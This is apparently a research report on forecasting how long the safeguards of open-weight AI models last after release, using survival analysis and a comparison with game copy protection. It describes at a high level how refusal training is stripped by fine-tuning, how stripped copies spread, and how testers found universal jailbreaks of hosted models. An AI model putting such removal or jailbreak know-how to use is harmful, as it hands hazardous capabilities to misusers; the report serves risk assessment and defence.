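# Forecasting how long the safeguards of open-weight AI models survive after release

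## Open weights, built-in safeguards and the comparison with copy protection

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. Developers commonly train such models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with making weapons, and some also try to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model. These safeguards are part of the download, so anyone who has it can change them, and sooner or later somebody may publish a copy in which they no longer work. The time from release to that event can be studied with survival analysis, the statistical methods used for the time until a machine part breaks or a patient relapses. These methods need a record of past cases. The record for AI models is short, so it makes sense to look for a longer one elsewhere, and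 the copy protection on computer games is the obvious candidate.

### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its input is a piece of text, and its output is a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. A computer picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until there is a whole answer. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, and these are the weights. They start out random. During training a program measures how badly the model predicts real text and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, over and over:

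θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the error on the current examples, ∇L for the slope of that error with respect to each weight, and η for the step size. After training, the weights hold everything the model has learned, from grammar to organic chemistry, and nothing in the file shows what each number does.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure, starting from finished weights and run for a shorter time on a smaller, narrower set of examples. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, says the first training costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. Fine-tuning costs far less, and people use it to adapt open-weight models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking. Developers also commonly use it to turn a raw text predictor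 into an assistant that declines some requests. But anyone who holds θ can apply the same formula, and their choice of examples determines how the weights change.

### Hosted services and downloads

A developer can let the public use a model without giving away the weights. Bengio and colleagues set out the options as a scale. Some models are used only inside the company. Others run on the developer's computers, and customers reach them through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API. In all these cases the weights stay on machines that the developer controls, and the models are usually called "closed", whereas an open-weight release lets users download the weights.

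People often call these releases "open source", though the term properly means more than releasing the weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves it for models that come with their training data and code, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the information about data that the standard definition requires. The distinction hardly matters for safeguards, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

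In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists several good reasons to publish weights. Users can adapt the model and run it privately, without sending data to its maker, and no company can change or withdraw it while they rely on it. Some safety research also needs the weights. But the fact that nobody can take the model away also makes its safeguards a problem.

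### Which protections stay behind and which travel

On a hosted service, the model's own training is one of several layers of protection. Filters, often small AI models, check both requests and answers. The developer can also watch for patterns of misuse, ask customers who they are, and close rule-breakers' accounts. These measures work because every request passes through the developer's computers, and AISI points out that nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public. A developer may publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can switch it off with trivial effort.

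The remaining protections are the built-in safeguards, which are part of the weights themselves. The most common is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of declining harmful requests. This changes how the model uses its knowledge but does not remove that knowledge. According to AISI, someone who has the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further to remove its knowledge of a hazardous subject, such as the parts of virology relevant to weapons, while preserving its other knowledge. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have found it difficult to remove, or even substantially alter, what a model has learned in training.

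The remaining approach is to leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that it does not have to be unlearned later. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) judge this to be the hardest of the currently available safeguards to remove after release. Their *Singapore Consensus* sets out research priorities agreed among scientists, companies and government institutes. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which filtering the training data protected against harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though filtering may also reduce useful abilities.

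The evidence on filtering is mixed. In the studies that Casper and colleagues review, filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. One team achieved this with less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though its filter also removed many harmless documents. Another team found that filtering had no useful effect on gpt-oss. The reviewers infer that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering but not for simple dispositions such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. Computer security is a difficult case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

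Some researchers try to train the model so that its other safeguards still work after someone retrains it. This is called tamper-resistant training.

### Why a release is final

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that it now flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. Users were downloading that model from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If it had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it, but the copies people had already downloaded would have kept working.

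Hosting sites can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual users. It does not stop a determined person who kept a copy or finds one posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot repair a weak safeguard with an update, because nobody has to install it and people who want the weak version have good reason not to. Better safeguards in a new release therefore protect only that release. Once a working altered copy of the old model has spread, the old model's safeguard cannot be restored.

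This also means that a forecast is most useful before release. The developer has to decide then, with no experience of that model, and cannot revise the decision after seeing how the model fares.

### How far open-weight models trail, and what a forecast would add

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The lifetime of their safeguards matters more than it would if the lag were years, because the world has had less time to get used to what the models can do. The latest estimate, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grows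 by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The estimate excludes private models, so open-weight models may be further behind what the leading companies have in-house.

Other estimates of overall ability are close to this. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives about three months for October 2025. Epoch AI measured an average of four months for January to May 2026. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

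The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to be wider in finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, where safeguards matter more than they do for essay writing. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the strongest open-weight model of October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model in this field at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

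The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, knowingly or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate. The *Singapore Consensus* gives a range of 3 to 12 months, varying by capability, and a more precise general estimate is hard to give.

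AISI treats the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. The lifetime of a built-in safeguard would add to that time. If a closed model first reaches some dangerous level of skill on day 0, an open-weight model reaches it G days later, and the open-weight model's safeguard lasts another T days, the skill becomes available without a safeguard on day G + T. Several groups measure G regularly, but T has to be forecast. With G at 64 days, as for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a safeguard that lasts a week gives defenders 71 days, and one that lasts half a year gives them about eight months.

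The sum is only right if no equally capable open-weight model has weaker protection. That assumption is generous, because when AISI tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyberattack tasks, their safeguards barely hindered the work.

### Copy protection

Copy protection refers to technical measures that keep people from using unauthorised copies of programs, films or music. An early computer game might start only with the original disk in the drive, while a recent one may first contact the publisher's server to confirm the purchase. For as long as publishers have used such measures, other people have worked to defeat them, whether to get free games, make money or gain a reputation. Removing the protection from the program produces a crack, while evading it from outside and leaving it in place is called a bypass. Many publishers pay for protection even though they know it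 will probably be defeated.

The comparison between copy protection and built-in safeguards rests on three points. The first is that the defender gives the attacker both the protection and what it protects. A game has to run on the buyer's machine, so that machine holds both the game and the copy-protection check. A downloaded model likewise contains both the ability to answer harmful requests and the training to refuse them. The attacker can therefore work at home for as long as it takes, and the defender learns of the attack only if the attacker publishes it.

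Secondly, most players could not crack a game and most users could not retrain a model, but they do not need to once someone else has put a cracked or retrained copy online. How long safeguards survive therefore depends on how quickly the fastest capable attacker can remove them, not on the average user's skill. Casper and colleagues report that there are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

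Third, the defender often aims only at delay. A game tends to sell best soon after its launch, so protection that fails some months later may already have paid for itself. For AI models, Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim can only be to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". That burden is measured in computing power, data and expert hours rather than in days. How long it delays attackers depends on how many people try and how badly they want to succeed.

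If the lifetimes of model safeguards follow the same pattern as those of copy protection, forecasters could use the long record of games to supplement the short record of open-weight models. Games offer some four decades of experience, while Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models begins in February 2023, with Meta's LLaMA. But the people who crack games and the people who alter models may differ in number, in skill and in what they stand to gain. What the protections guard also differs. Someone who cracks a game's copy protection gets a complete game, but a model whose developer filtered the training data may contain little of the knowledge an attacker wants, and the attacker would have to supply the rest.

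## When a safeguard counts as removed, and how to measure the time

Measuring how long a safeguard lasts requires a start date and an end date. The end date is hard to determine because people who call a safeguard "removed" may mean any of four events, which can occur months apart.

### Four possible end points

The earliest event that could count as removal is often a demonstration, in which researchers alter a copy of the model, show that it now complies with harmful requests, and report the result without releasing the copy. Publication happens when someone puts an altered copy online for others to download. That copy may have lost much of the original's ability, so a usable copy, one that complies and is still about as capable as the original, can take longer to appear. Restored knowledge applies only to models whose developer deleted hazardous knowledge or left it out of the training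 data, and happens when someone puts that knowledge back.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, keeps hazardous biology out of its training data, and publishes its weights on 1 March. The dates might run as follows.

| Event | What happens | Date | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A university group reports that it has removed the refusals, but keeps its copy private | 3 March | 2 days |
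| Publication | A hobbyist uploads a copy that answers nearly every harmful request but makes many mistakes | 6 March | 5 days |
| Usable copy | Someone uploads a copy that complies and performs about as well as the original | 29 March | 28 days |
| Restored knowledge | Nobody has put the missing biology back by 1 December | None yet | More than 275 days |

A critic could write that this model's safeguards lasted two days, the developer could reply that they have held for nine months, and both would have a case. If a published copy also counts as a demonstration, some of the dates have a fixed order:

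T_demonstration ≤ T_publication ≤ T_usable

Restored knowledge can fall anywhere in relation to these, or never happen.

The gaps between the dates matter because different people can act at different points. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), produced jointly by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, distinguishes four groups. Ordinary users do not alter weights. Skilled developers can alter them with modest hardware and public tools, professional teams can retrain a whole model, and well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computers comparable to a model developer's. A demonstration shows that somebody in the more skilled groups can remove the safeguard, but ordinary users gain nothing from it until one of those groups publishes a copy of the altered model.

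How long a model goes without knowledge filtered out of its training data seems to depend heavily on the kind of model, so a lifetime measured on a language model is a poor guide to a protein model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered text on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) out of the training data of language models. The models' dangerous knowledge stayed low through up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens, or word fragments. But for models trained on biological data such as protein sequences, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that retraining can rapidly recover excluded knowledge in some cases. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute judged filtering in open-weight protein models effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

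### Willingness and ability

A model trained to refuse questions about a pathogen may well contain the information needed to answer them. A model that never saw the relevant texts may try to answer and get it wrong. To get useful answers, someone would have to overcome the refusals of the first model but supply the second with the missing knowledge. An evaluator who counts only refusals or only correct answers would miss this difference.

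Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure the two separately and then multiply them. Let w be the share of harmful requests that a model answers, and a the share of questions on a hazardous subject that it gets right. Their estimate of the model's "effective dangerous capabilities" is w × a, and the safety gap is the difference that removal makes:

safety gap = (w × a)_stripped − (w × a)_original

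For w, the team assembled 1,111 open-ended requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and used another AI model to judge whether each reply complied. For a, they used a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions in the same fields. The questions themselves are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The team also scored whichever option the model rated most probable, so even a model inclined to refuse received a score for its knowledge.

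When Tse and colleagues applied this to biology in Meta's Llama 3 family, the original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, and those with the safeguard removed complied with up to 95%. Removal hardly changed accuracy, which ranged from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest. If removal raises w from 0.04 to 0.95, the gap is 0.50 at an accuracy of 0.55 and 0.77 at an accuracy of 0.85. Because the same loss of refusals produces a larger gap in a more capable model, Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate the gap before deciding how large a model to train.

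The product is useful for comparing risks but not for deciding when a safeguard was removed. A copy with w = 0.5 and a = 0.8 scores 0.40, and so does a copy with w = 0.8 and a = 0.5, although the first refuses half of all harmful requests and the second refuses only a fifth but gets fewer knowledge questions right. Guessing also inflates the score. With four options per question, random guesses are right about 25% of the time, so a copy with none of the relevant knowledge that answers 95% of requests would still score about 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues caution that their knowledge questions are only a stand-in, so the measure overestimates the danger if models do worse on truly dangerous questions than on harmless ones in the same field.

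### Hard cases

Safeguards are usually removed by degrees. Suppose an original model answers 4% of harmful requests, an altered copy from day 3 answers 30%, one from day 10 answers 70% and one from day 40 answers 95%. With a threshold of 50% the safeguard lasted ten days, and with a threshold of 90% it lasted forty. Either threshold is defensible, but a forecaster has to choose one before looking at the dates, to avoid picking the one that gives a welcome answer. The choice of requests matters as well, because a copy may answer questions about fraud and still decline those about biological weapons. The original model also has to be below the threshold at release, or there is no lifetime to measure. Dombrowski and colleagues found that one Llama model with 70 billion parameters complied far more often than the rest of its family before anyone had altered it.

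Some stripped copies have become less able. In the same experiments, one kind of removal made models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original's, with smaller losses in larger models. Multiple-choice scores did not show this loss. A test for a usable copy therefore has to include open-ended questions, or it will pass copies that have kept their facts but lost much of their fluency. Another kind of removal caused no material loss, so a usable copy can appear on the day of publication.

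Safeguards can also be removed by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. A company that adapts a model for customer service and publishes the result may release a copy without working safeguards and never find out. Anyone can download that copy and misuse it, so it makes sense to count it if it passes the test, whatever its maker intended.

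Private removal is a more serious difficulty. A government or a criminal group could strip a model on its first day without anyone else knowing. The first public copy gives only the latest date by which someone had managed it:

T_private ≤ T_public

Public lifetimes thus overstate the protection against well-resourced actors, who do not need anyone else's copy. They better reflect the protection against the far larger number of people who depend on what they can find online. Even for this group, the recorded lifetimes may be too long, because a search can miss an early copy. Casper and colleagues stress how hard it is to track the spread of open-weight models.

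An obscure model may have no altered copies because nobody was interested in making one. Statisticians would record it as a censored case, meaning that only a minimum lifetime is known. This is reasonable for predicting when a public copy will appear, since lack of interest can delay it, but misleading for judging the strength of the safeguard. Two years without an attempt look the same in a list of dates as two years of failed attempts, so each date needs a measure of interest beside it, such as the number of downloads.

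Researchers sometimes remove a safeguard before the model is public. At the time of their review, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with reported tests under hostile fine-tuning before release. If a demonstration ended a safeguard's lifetime, a test that removed the safeguard before release would make that lifetime negative, and developers who test carefully would have worse records than developers who do not test at all. Because the count of days begins only when the public can download the model, a demonstration before release is better treated as evidence about how much effort an attacker needs.

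Staged releases raise a similar question about when to start the count. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Counting from the announcement would include weeks when the developer still controlled the weights, which would overstate how long the built-in safeguard survived. The count should start when the public can download the weights, or when they leak if that happens first.

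Casper and colleagues describe a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats but could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper. Nobody had changed the weights, so this does not count as restoring the knowledge, and no built-in safeguard has failed. But the user still gets an answer, so a long lifetime for missing knowledge may overstate how long the protection is useful.

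### Days since release and attacker effort

Days since release are easy to check, and they allow direct comparison with the lag of open-weight models and with records of game protection. But the number of days depends on more than the strength of the safeguard. Other factors affect it too, including how many people want the model, what hardware it needs and whether suitable tools already exist. A weak safeguard can therefore last longer than a strong one if few people are interested in the model it protects.

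Attacker effort is a more direct measure of a safeguard's strength. Researchers can measure it before release, under the same conditions for several models, and it gives some idea of which groups could remove the safeguard. But they have not agreed on a unit. Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, computing power and effort among the measures in use, and there is no fixed rate for converting between them. If the limits in *Deep Ignorance*, 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, come from the same run, each step used 30,000 tokens. Another team using 3,000 tokens a step could also report 10,000 steps with a tenth of the data.

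The result also depends on who does the measuring. Casper and colleagues report that developers of new defences often describe resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but the best result that has held up when others tested it is around several hundred steps. Ordinary refusal training and unlearning fail within dozens of steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues leave open whether collecting suitable training data would delay attackers longer. The largest models cost more to attack because, as Tse and colleagues point out, running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise.

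Effort and days are related, but not in proportion. A simple way to write the relation is

T = s + E/r + p

where s is the number of days before a capable person starts work, E the hours of work that removal takes, r the hours worked per day and p the days between success and publication. Say that someone starts on day 10, works eight hours a day and publishes at once. If removal takes 40 hours, the copy appears on day 15. If it takes 4 hours, it appears halfway through day 10. Making the safeguard ten times as costly to remove has bought four and a half days. For a model that people are waiting to strip, s is close to zero and most of the delay comes from the work itself. For a model that interests nobody, s may be so long that E hardly matters.

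Laboratory figures for effort also apply only to the attacks that researchers tried. A new method can cut E for many models at once, and no one could predict this from the earlier measurements. Dates of past removals at least reflect the effects of new methods that have already appeared.

### Expert hours on hosted models

Testers have also measured the effort needed to bypass the safeguards of hosted models, in working time instead of training steps. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that gets a model to comply with a range of requests it should refuse. Both tests concerned the misuse of biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. The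 later system took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. It has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

These figures show that developers can make an attack take much more work within half a year if they invest in it. The figures do not apply to downloaded models. Part of the improvement came from layers outside the model, such as real-time monitoring, which do not protect a downloaded copy. A jailbreak is also closer to a bypass than to a crack, and the company can repair the weakness afterwards. The institute found that attacks on open-weight models took much less time than attacks on well-defended hosted models, but about as long as attacks on hosted models with weaker defences.

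The seven hours also cover only one expert's work on one system and exclude the time before anyone starts. Expert hours may not remain a stable unit either, because when software does most of the searching, the hours a person spends no longer measure how hard the search was. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The institute also cautions that compliance alone may not indicate risk, since the answers may be wrong or of no use to a novice. This caution applies to open-weight models too.

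### The definition used from here on

A dated public event is the best endpoint for forecasting when people without special skills will get hold of an unprotected model. In the rest of this report, the lifetime of a built-in safeguard is the number of days from publication of the weights to publication of the first altered copy that passes a stated test.

For refusal training, the test has to specify a set of harmful requests that the original declines, the share of them that the copy must answer, and how much of the original's performance on ordinary tasks the copy must keep. For missing knowledge, the copy must also answer questions on the hazardous subject correctly at a stated rate, well above both guessing and the original's score. If a model has both kinds of safeguard, each has its own lifetime. If someone has measured the attacker's effort, it should be reported with its unit alongside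 the date.

If the only evidence that a copy's safeguard was removed is the uploader's own description, the removal date is provisional. If the copy turns out to fail the test for removal, the safeguard counts as surviving until another copy passes.

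## Survival curves, hazard rates and incomplete data

On any given day, some open-weight models have lost a safeguard. The rest are censored cases, where the safeguard still works and only its minimum lifetime is known. A forecast has to use both groups. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still well, and their methods apply to safeguards with little change.

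### Survival and hazard

Let T be the lifetime of a protection in days. The survival function gives the probability that the protection is still intact at time t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

It starts at 1 on the day of release and can only fall or stay level. The hazard is the rate at which protections that have lasted until t fail in the next moment. With Δ as a very short stretch of time, it is the limit of this ratio as Δ shrinks to zero:

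h(t) = P(T < t + Δ, given that T ≥ t) / Δ

The condition T ≥ t means that the hazard measures failures only among protections that have survived to time t. If 50 of 100 protections fail in the first month and 25 in the second, the number of failures halves, but the hazard stays the same because half of the remaining protections fail each month. The hazard is a rate, not a probability, so it can be greater than 1. A constant hazard of 2 per month means an average wait of half a month before failure.

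During a short interval Δ, a share h(t)Δ of the surviving protections fails, which leaves

S(t + Δ) ≈ S(t) × (1 − h(t)Δ)

Multiplying these factors together from release to day t, with ever shorter intervals, gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

Anyone who knows the hazard at every moment can therefore calculate the survival curve, and vice versa. The integral of the hazard up to time t is the cumulative hazard. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, describes it as the number of events expected for each individual by time t if the event could happen repeatedly.

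The simplest case is a constant hazard h, for which S(t) = exp(−ht). The mean lifetime is 1/h and the median is about 0.69/h, so a hazard of 1% a day gives a mean of 100 days and a median of 69. The mean is higher because a few very long lifetimes pull it up. A constant hazard also means that a safeguard that has lasted a year is as likely to fail in the next day as one that has just been released.

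### Ten invented protections

In an invented example, ten safeguards are released and six fail, on days 1, 3, 7, 30, 30 and 90. The publisher withdraws another on day 60 while it is still intact. The other three are intact when last observed, two on day 180 and one on day 365. These three and the withdrawn one are censored.

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the survival curve without assuming a shape for the hazard. On each day with a failure, the analyst counts the safeguards that were intact and under observation just before the failures (n) and those that failed that day (d), then multiplies the previous value of the curve by 1 − d/n.

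| Day | Intact and under observation just before | Failures | Share surviving the day | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 7 | 2 | 5/7 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.375 |

The withdrawn protection counts among the survivors on day 30, when it was still being observed, but not on day 90, so four are left on that day instead of five. After day 90 the curve stays at 0.375 because nothing else fails.

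The Kaplan–Meier median is 30 days, the first day on which the curve reaches 0.5. This figure is rough because there are so few cases. The usual 95% confidence interval for the 50% survival estimate at day 30 is about 19% to 81%.

Averaging only the six known lifetimes underestimates how long protections last, because it omits the four that had not failed when observation ended, which lasted longest or might have. *DeepSurv*, a paper on predicting patients' survival, warns that discarding such censored cases can bias a model. The bias here is large, since the six lifetimes average 26.8 days, while all ten would average 94.6 days even if the other four had failed the moment observation ended. The 26.8-day average happens to be close to the Kaplan–Meier median, but it covers only protections that failed early enough for someone to see it.

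Another estimate assumes a constant hazard and divides the number of failures by the total time under observation. The ten protections were observed intact for a combined 946 days, and six failed, so the hazard is 6/946, or about 0.63% a day. That implies a mean lifetime of 158 days and a median of 109. This method uses the censored cases, yet its median is more than three times the Kaplan–Meier median.

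A constant hazard of 0.63% a day predicts that 96% of protections survive the first week, but only 70% did. The observed hazard fell over time. There were three failures in 60 days of combined observation during the first week, or 5% a day, and three in 431 days between day 7 and day 90, or 0.7% a day. After day 90 there were none in 455 days. The constant-hazard estimate averages these periods, so it understates the risk in the first week and overstates it after day 90. A publisher who relied on it would expect 0.4 failures among ten products in the first week, when many of the sales take place, rather than the three observed.

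The example assumes that the failure dates are exact. In practice, someone has to search for altered copies, perhaps only once a month. If a copy appeared between two searches, the lifetime is interval-censored, meaning that the failure date is known only to fall between them. If the first search already finds a copy, the lifetime is left-censored, and only its maximum is known. Recording the search date as the failure date makes lifetimes look longer than they were.

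### Falling and rising hazards

A common way to allow for a changing hazard is the Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k to a time scale λ:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k−1)

The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls over time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues give patients recovering from surgery as an example of a falling hazard and leukaemia patients as an example of a rising one. The hazard for a safeguard might fall as attackers lose interest, or rise as they learn how the safeguard works.

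The Weibull curve that best fits the ten invented cases has k of about 0.45 and λ of about 185 days. Its hazard on day 100 is roughly a twelfth of that on day 1. It predicts a median survival of about 83 days and 80% survival at day 7, which is much closer to the observed 70% than the constant-hazard prediction. But a Weibull hazard cannot rise and then fall, so it cannot describe a protection that is safe for a month while attackers study it, fails easily in the next month, and then survives because attackers have lost interest.

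The average hazard of a group of protections can fall even if no single protection becomes safer with age. Suppose that half of the protections are weak and fail at a constant rate of 10% a day, while the other half are strong and fail at a constant 0.2% a day. On the day of release the average hazard is 5.1% a day. By day 30 nearly all the weak ones have failed, so about 95% of the survivors are strong and the average hazard has fallen to 0.7% a day.

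Statisticians call unmeasured differences in risk within a group frailty, because the frailer members tend to die first. According to *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging*, these differences progressively slow the rise of the group's hazard, and they occur even among genetically identical laboratory animals in controlled conditions. Released models differ far more, in size, popularity and training. A safeguard that has survived for six months is therefore probably one of the stronger ones or belongs to a less popular model, and its record is little help in predicting how a new safeguard will do in its first week.

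### Protections that might never fail

In the extreme case, some protections have a hazard of zero. If π is the durable fraction, the share that would never fail in practice, and S_u(t) is the survival function of the others, then

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S_u(t)

The curve falls towards π and levels off there. The ten invented protections seem to fit this pattern, with a plateau at 0.375 from day 90 onwards, but ten cases observed for a year or less are not enough to show whether over a third of such protections are permanent. The Weibull curve above, which has no durable fraction, also fits the data fairly well. It predicts that about 11% of the protections will be intact after three years, compared with 37.5% if the plateau is real.

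Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, show that even thousands of cases may not be enough to establish whether there is a durable fraction, meaning a share of cases that never fail. They simulated 5,000 cases in two groups and ended observation of each case at some point between 2 and 3 units of time. The survival curves levelled off and passed standard tests for a plateau and for sufficiently long observation, and the fitted durable fractions were 54% and 56%. When they extended observation of the same cases to between 6 and 7 units, the curves levelled off at about 25%. The true durable fraction was zero. The curves had levelled off because the simulated hazard rose and fell in waves, and both times observation ended during or soon after a lull.

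Waves of failures are plausible for both copy protection and model safeguards, since attacks may pause until somebody finds a new method. A long plateau is therefore evidence only about the period it covers. Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, propose a more practical standard than showing that failure after the end of observation is impossible. They test whether its probability, among cases that can fail at all, is below a small threshold such as 1%. The analyst must assume that failures become steadily rarer late in the record, and a new wave would break that assumption. They also recommend starting from the assumption that observation was too short, because wrongly believing it was long enough does more damage than the opposite mistake.

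### Events that prevent a failure

Some protections end before anyone breaks them. For example, a publisher may remove the copy protection from an old game, after which nobody can crack it. Statisticians call such events competing risks. How to treat them depends on what the forecaster wants to know.

In the invented example, the Kaplan–Meier curve puts the probability of failure by day 90 at 62.5%. That figure assumes that publishers never withdraw a protection. To estimate how many protections will actually fail, the analyst has to treat withdrawal as a separate outcome. By day 30, 50% have failed. One of the five survivors is withdrawn on day 60, and one of the remaining four fails on day 90. Each is 10% of the original group, so by day 90, 60% have failed, 10% have been withdrawn and 30% are intact.

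The difference is small here because there was only one withdrawal. Putter and Andersen describe a larger case, in which 154 of 1,406 leukaemia patients relapsed after bone marrow transplants and 343 died without relapsing. Treating the deaths as ordinary censoring gave relapse probabilities of about 13% and 15% for the two age groups, whereas the correct calculation gave about 11% and 14%. The simpler method also made it look as if older patients were cured more often, when in fact they more often died before relapsing.

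Withdrawing an open-weight model rarely ends the observation of its safeguards, because people keep their copies. A better model may draw attackers away, which lowers the old safeguard's hazard rate, but the safeguard can still fail. Forecasters should therefore keep counting the days it survives after the model becomes obsolete.

### Comparing protections

Developers also want to know whether one kind of protection outlasts another. A common way to compare two groups is the hazard ratio, which is one group's hazard divided by the other's at the same age. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues analyse a trial of 164 lung cancer patients in which adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy gave a hazard ratio of 0.58 for relapse. This means that, at any given time, patients who had not yet relapsed had a 42% lower risk of relapse if they were given both treatments rather than radiotherapy alone. The median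 time to relapse was 402 days with both treatments, compared with 232 days with radiotherapy alone.

Cox regression estimates the effects of several characteristics at once:

h(t, x) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the characteristics, such as the size of a model or the type of safeguard, and h₀(t) is the hazard when all of them are zero. Each exp(β) is a hazard ratio. The analyst does not have to specify the shape of h₀(t), which helps when it is unknown. If a new safeguard has a hazard ratio of 0.5 relative to an old one, its survival probability at any time is the square root of the old one's, so when 25% of the old safeguards survive, 50% of the new ones do.

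Cox regression assumes that the hazard ratio stays the same over time. That assumption would fail if a new safeguard confused attackers for two weeks and was no better than the old one afterwards. Cox regression also assumes that every case will eventually fail. According to *A Weibull mixture cure frailty model for high-dimensional covariates*, using it when some cases never will can underestimate the hazard, and overestimate the survival, of those that can. To predict when a safeguard will fail, a forecaster needs an estimate of the baseline hazard h₀(t) as well as the hazard ratio, and therefore a record of similar cases.

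### From attacker effort to days

A safeguard that takes more work to remove delays each attacker, and it also reduces the number of people who can succeed. If attempts arrive at a rate a, and a share p of the people making them can afford the necessary effort, the hazard is

h = a × p

and the mean wait is 1/(a × p). With twenty attempts a month and p = 5%, one successful attempt arrives per month on average, so the mean lifetime is one month. If a better safeguard reduces p to 0.5%, the mean lifetime is ten months.

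A tenfold reduction in p multiplies the lifetime by ten, but a tenfold increase in cost may not reduce p by that much. Raising the cost from $10 to $100 would exclude hardly anyone who is seriously interested, while raising it from $10,000 to $100,000 might exclude nearly everyone. The effect depends on how many potential attackers have budgets between the old cost and the new one, which laboratory tests do not measure.

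The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, that everyone who can afford the effort succeeds, and that the work itself takes little time compared with the wait. Neither a nor p has to stay constant. If they change over time, the survival function becomes

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ a(u)p(u) du)

Interest in a new model probably peaks around its release, so *a* then falls and lowers the hazard. Cheaper computing and better tools raise *p*. A new method can raise *p* for many models on the same day, and a forecast has to allow for this common shock separately.

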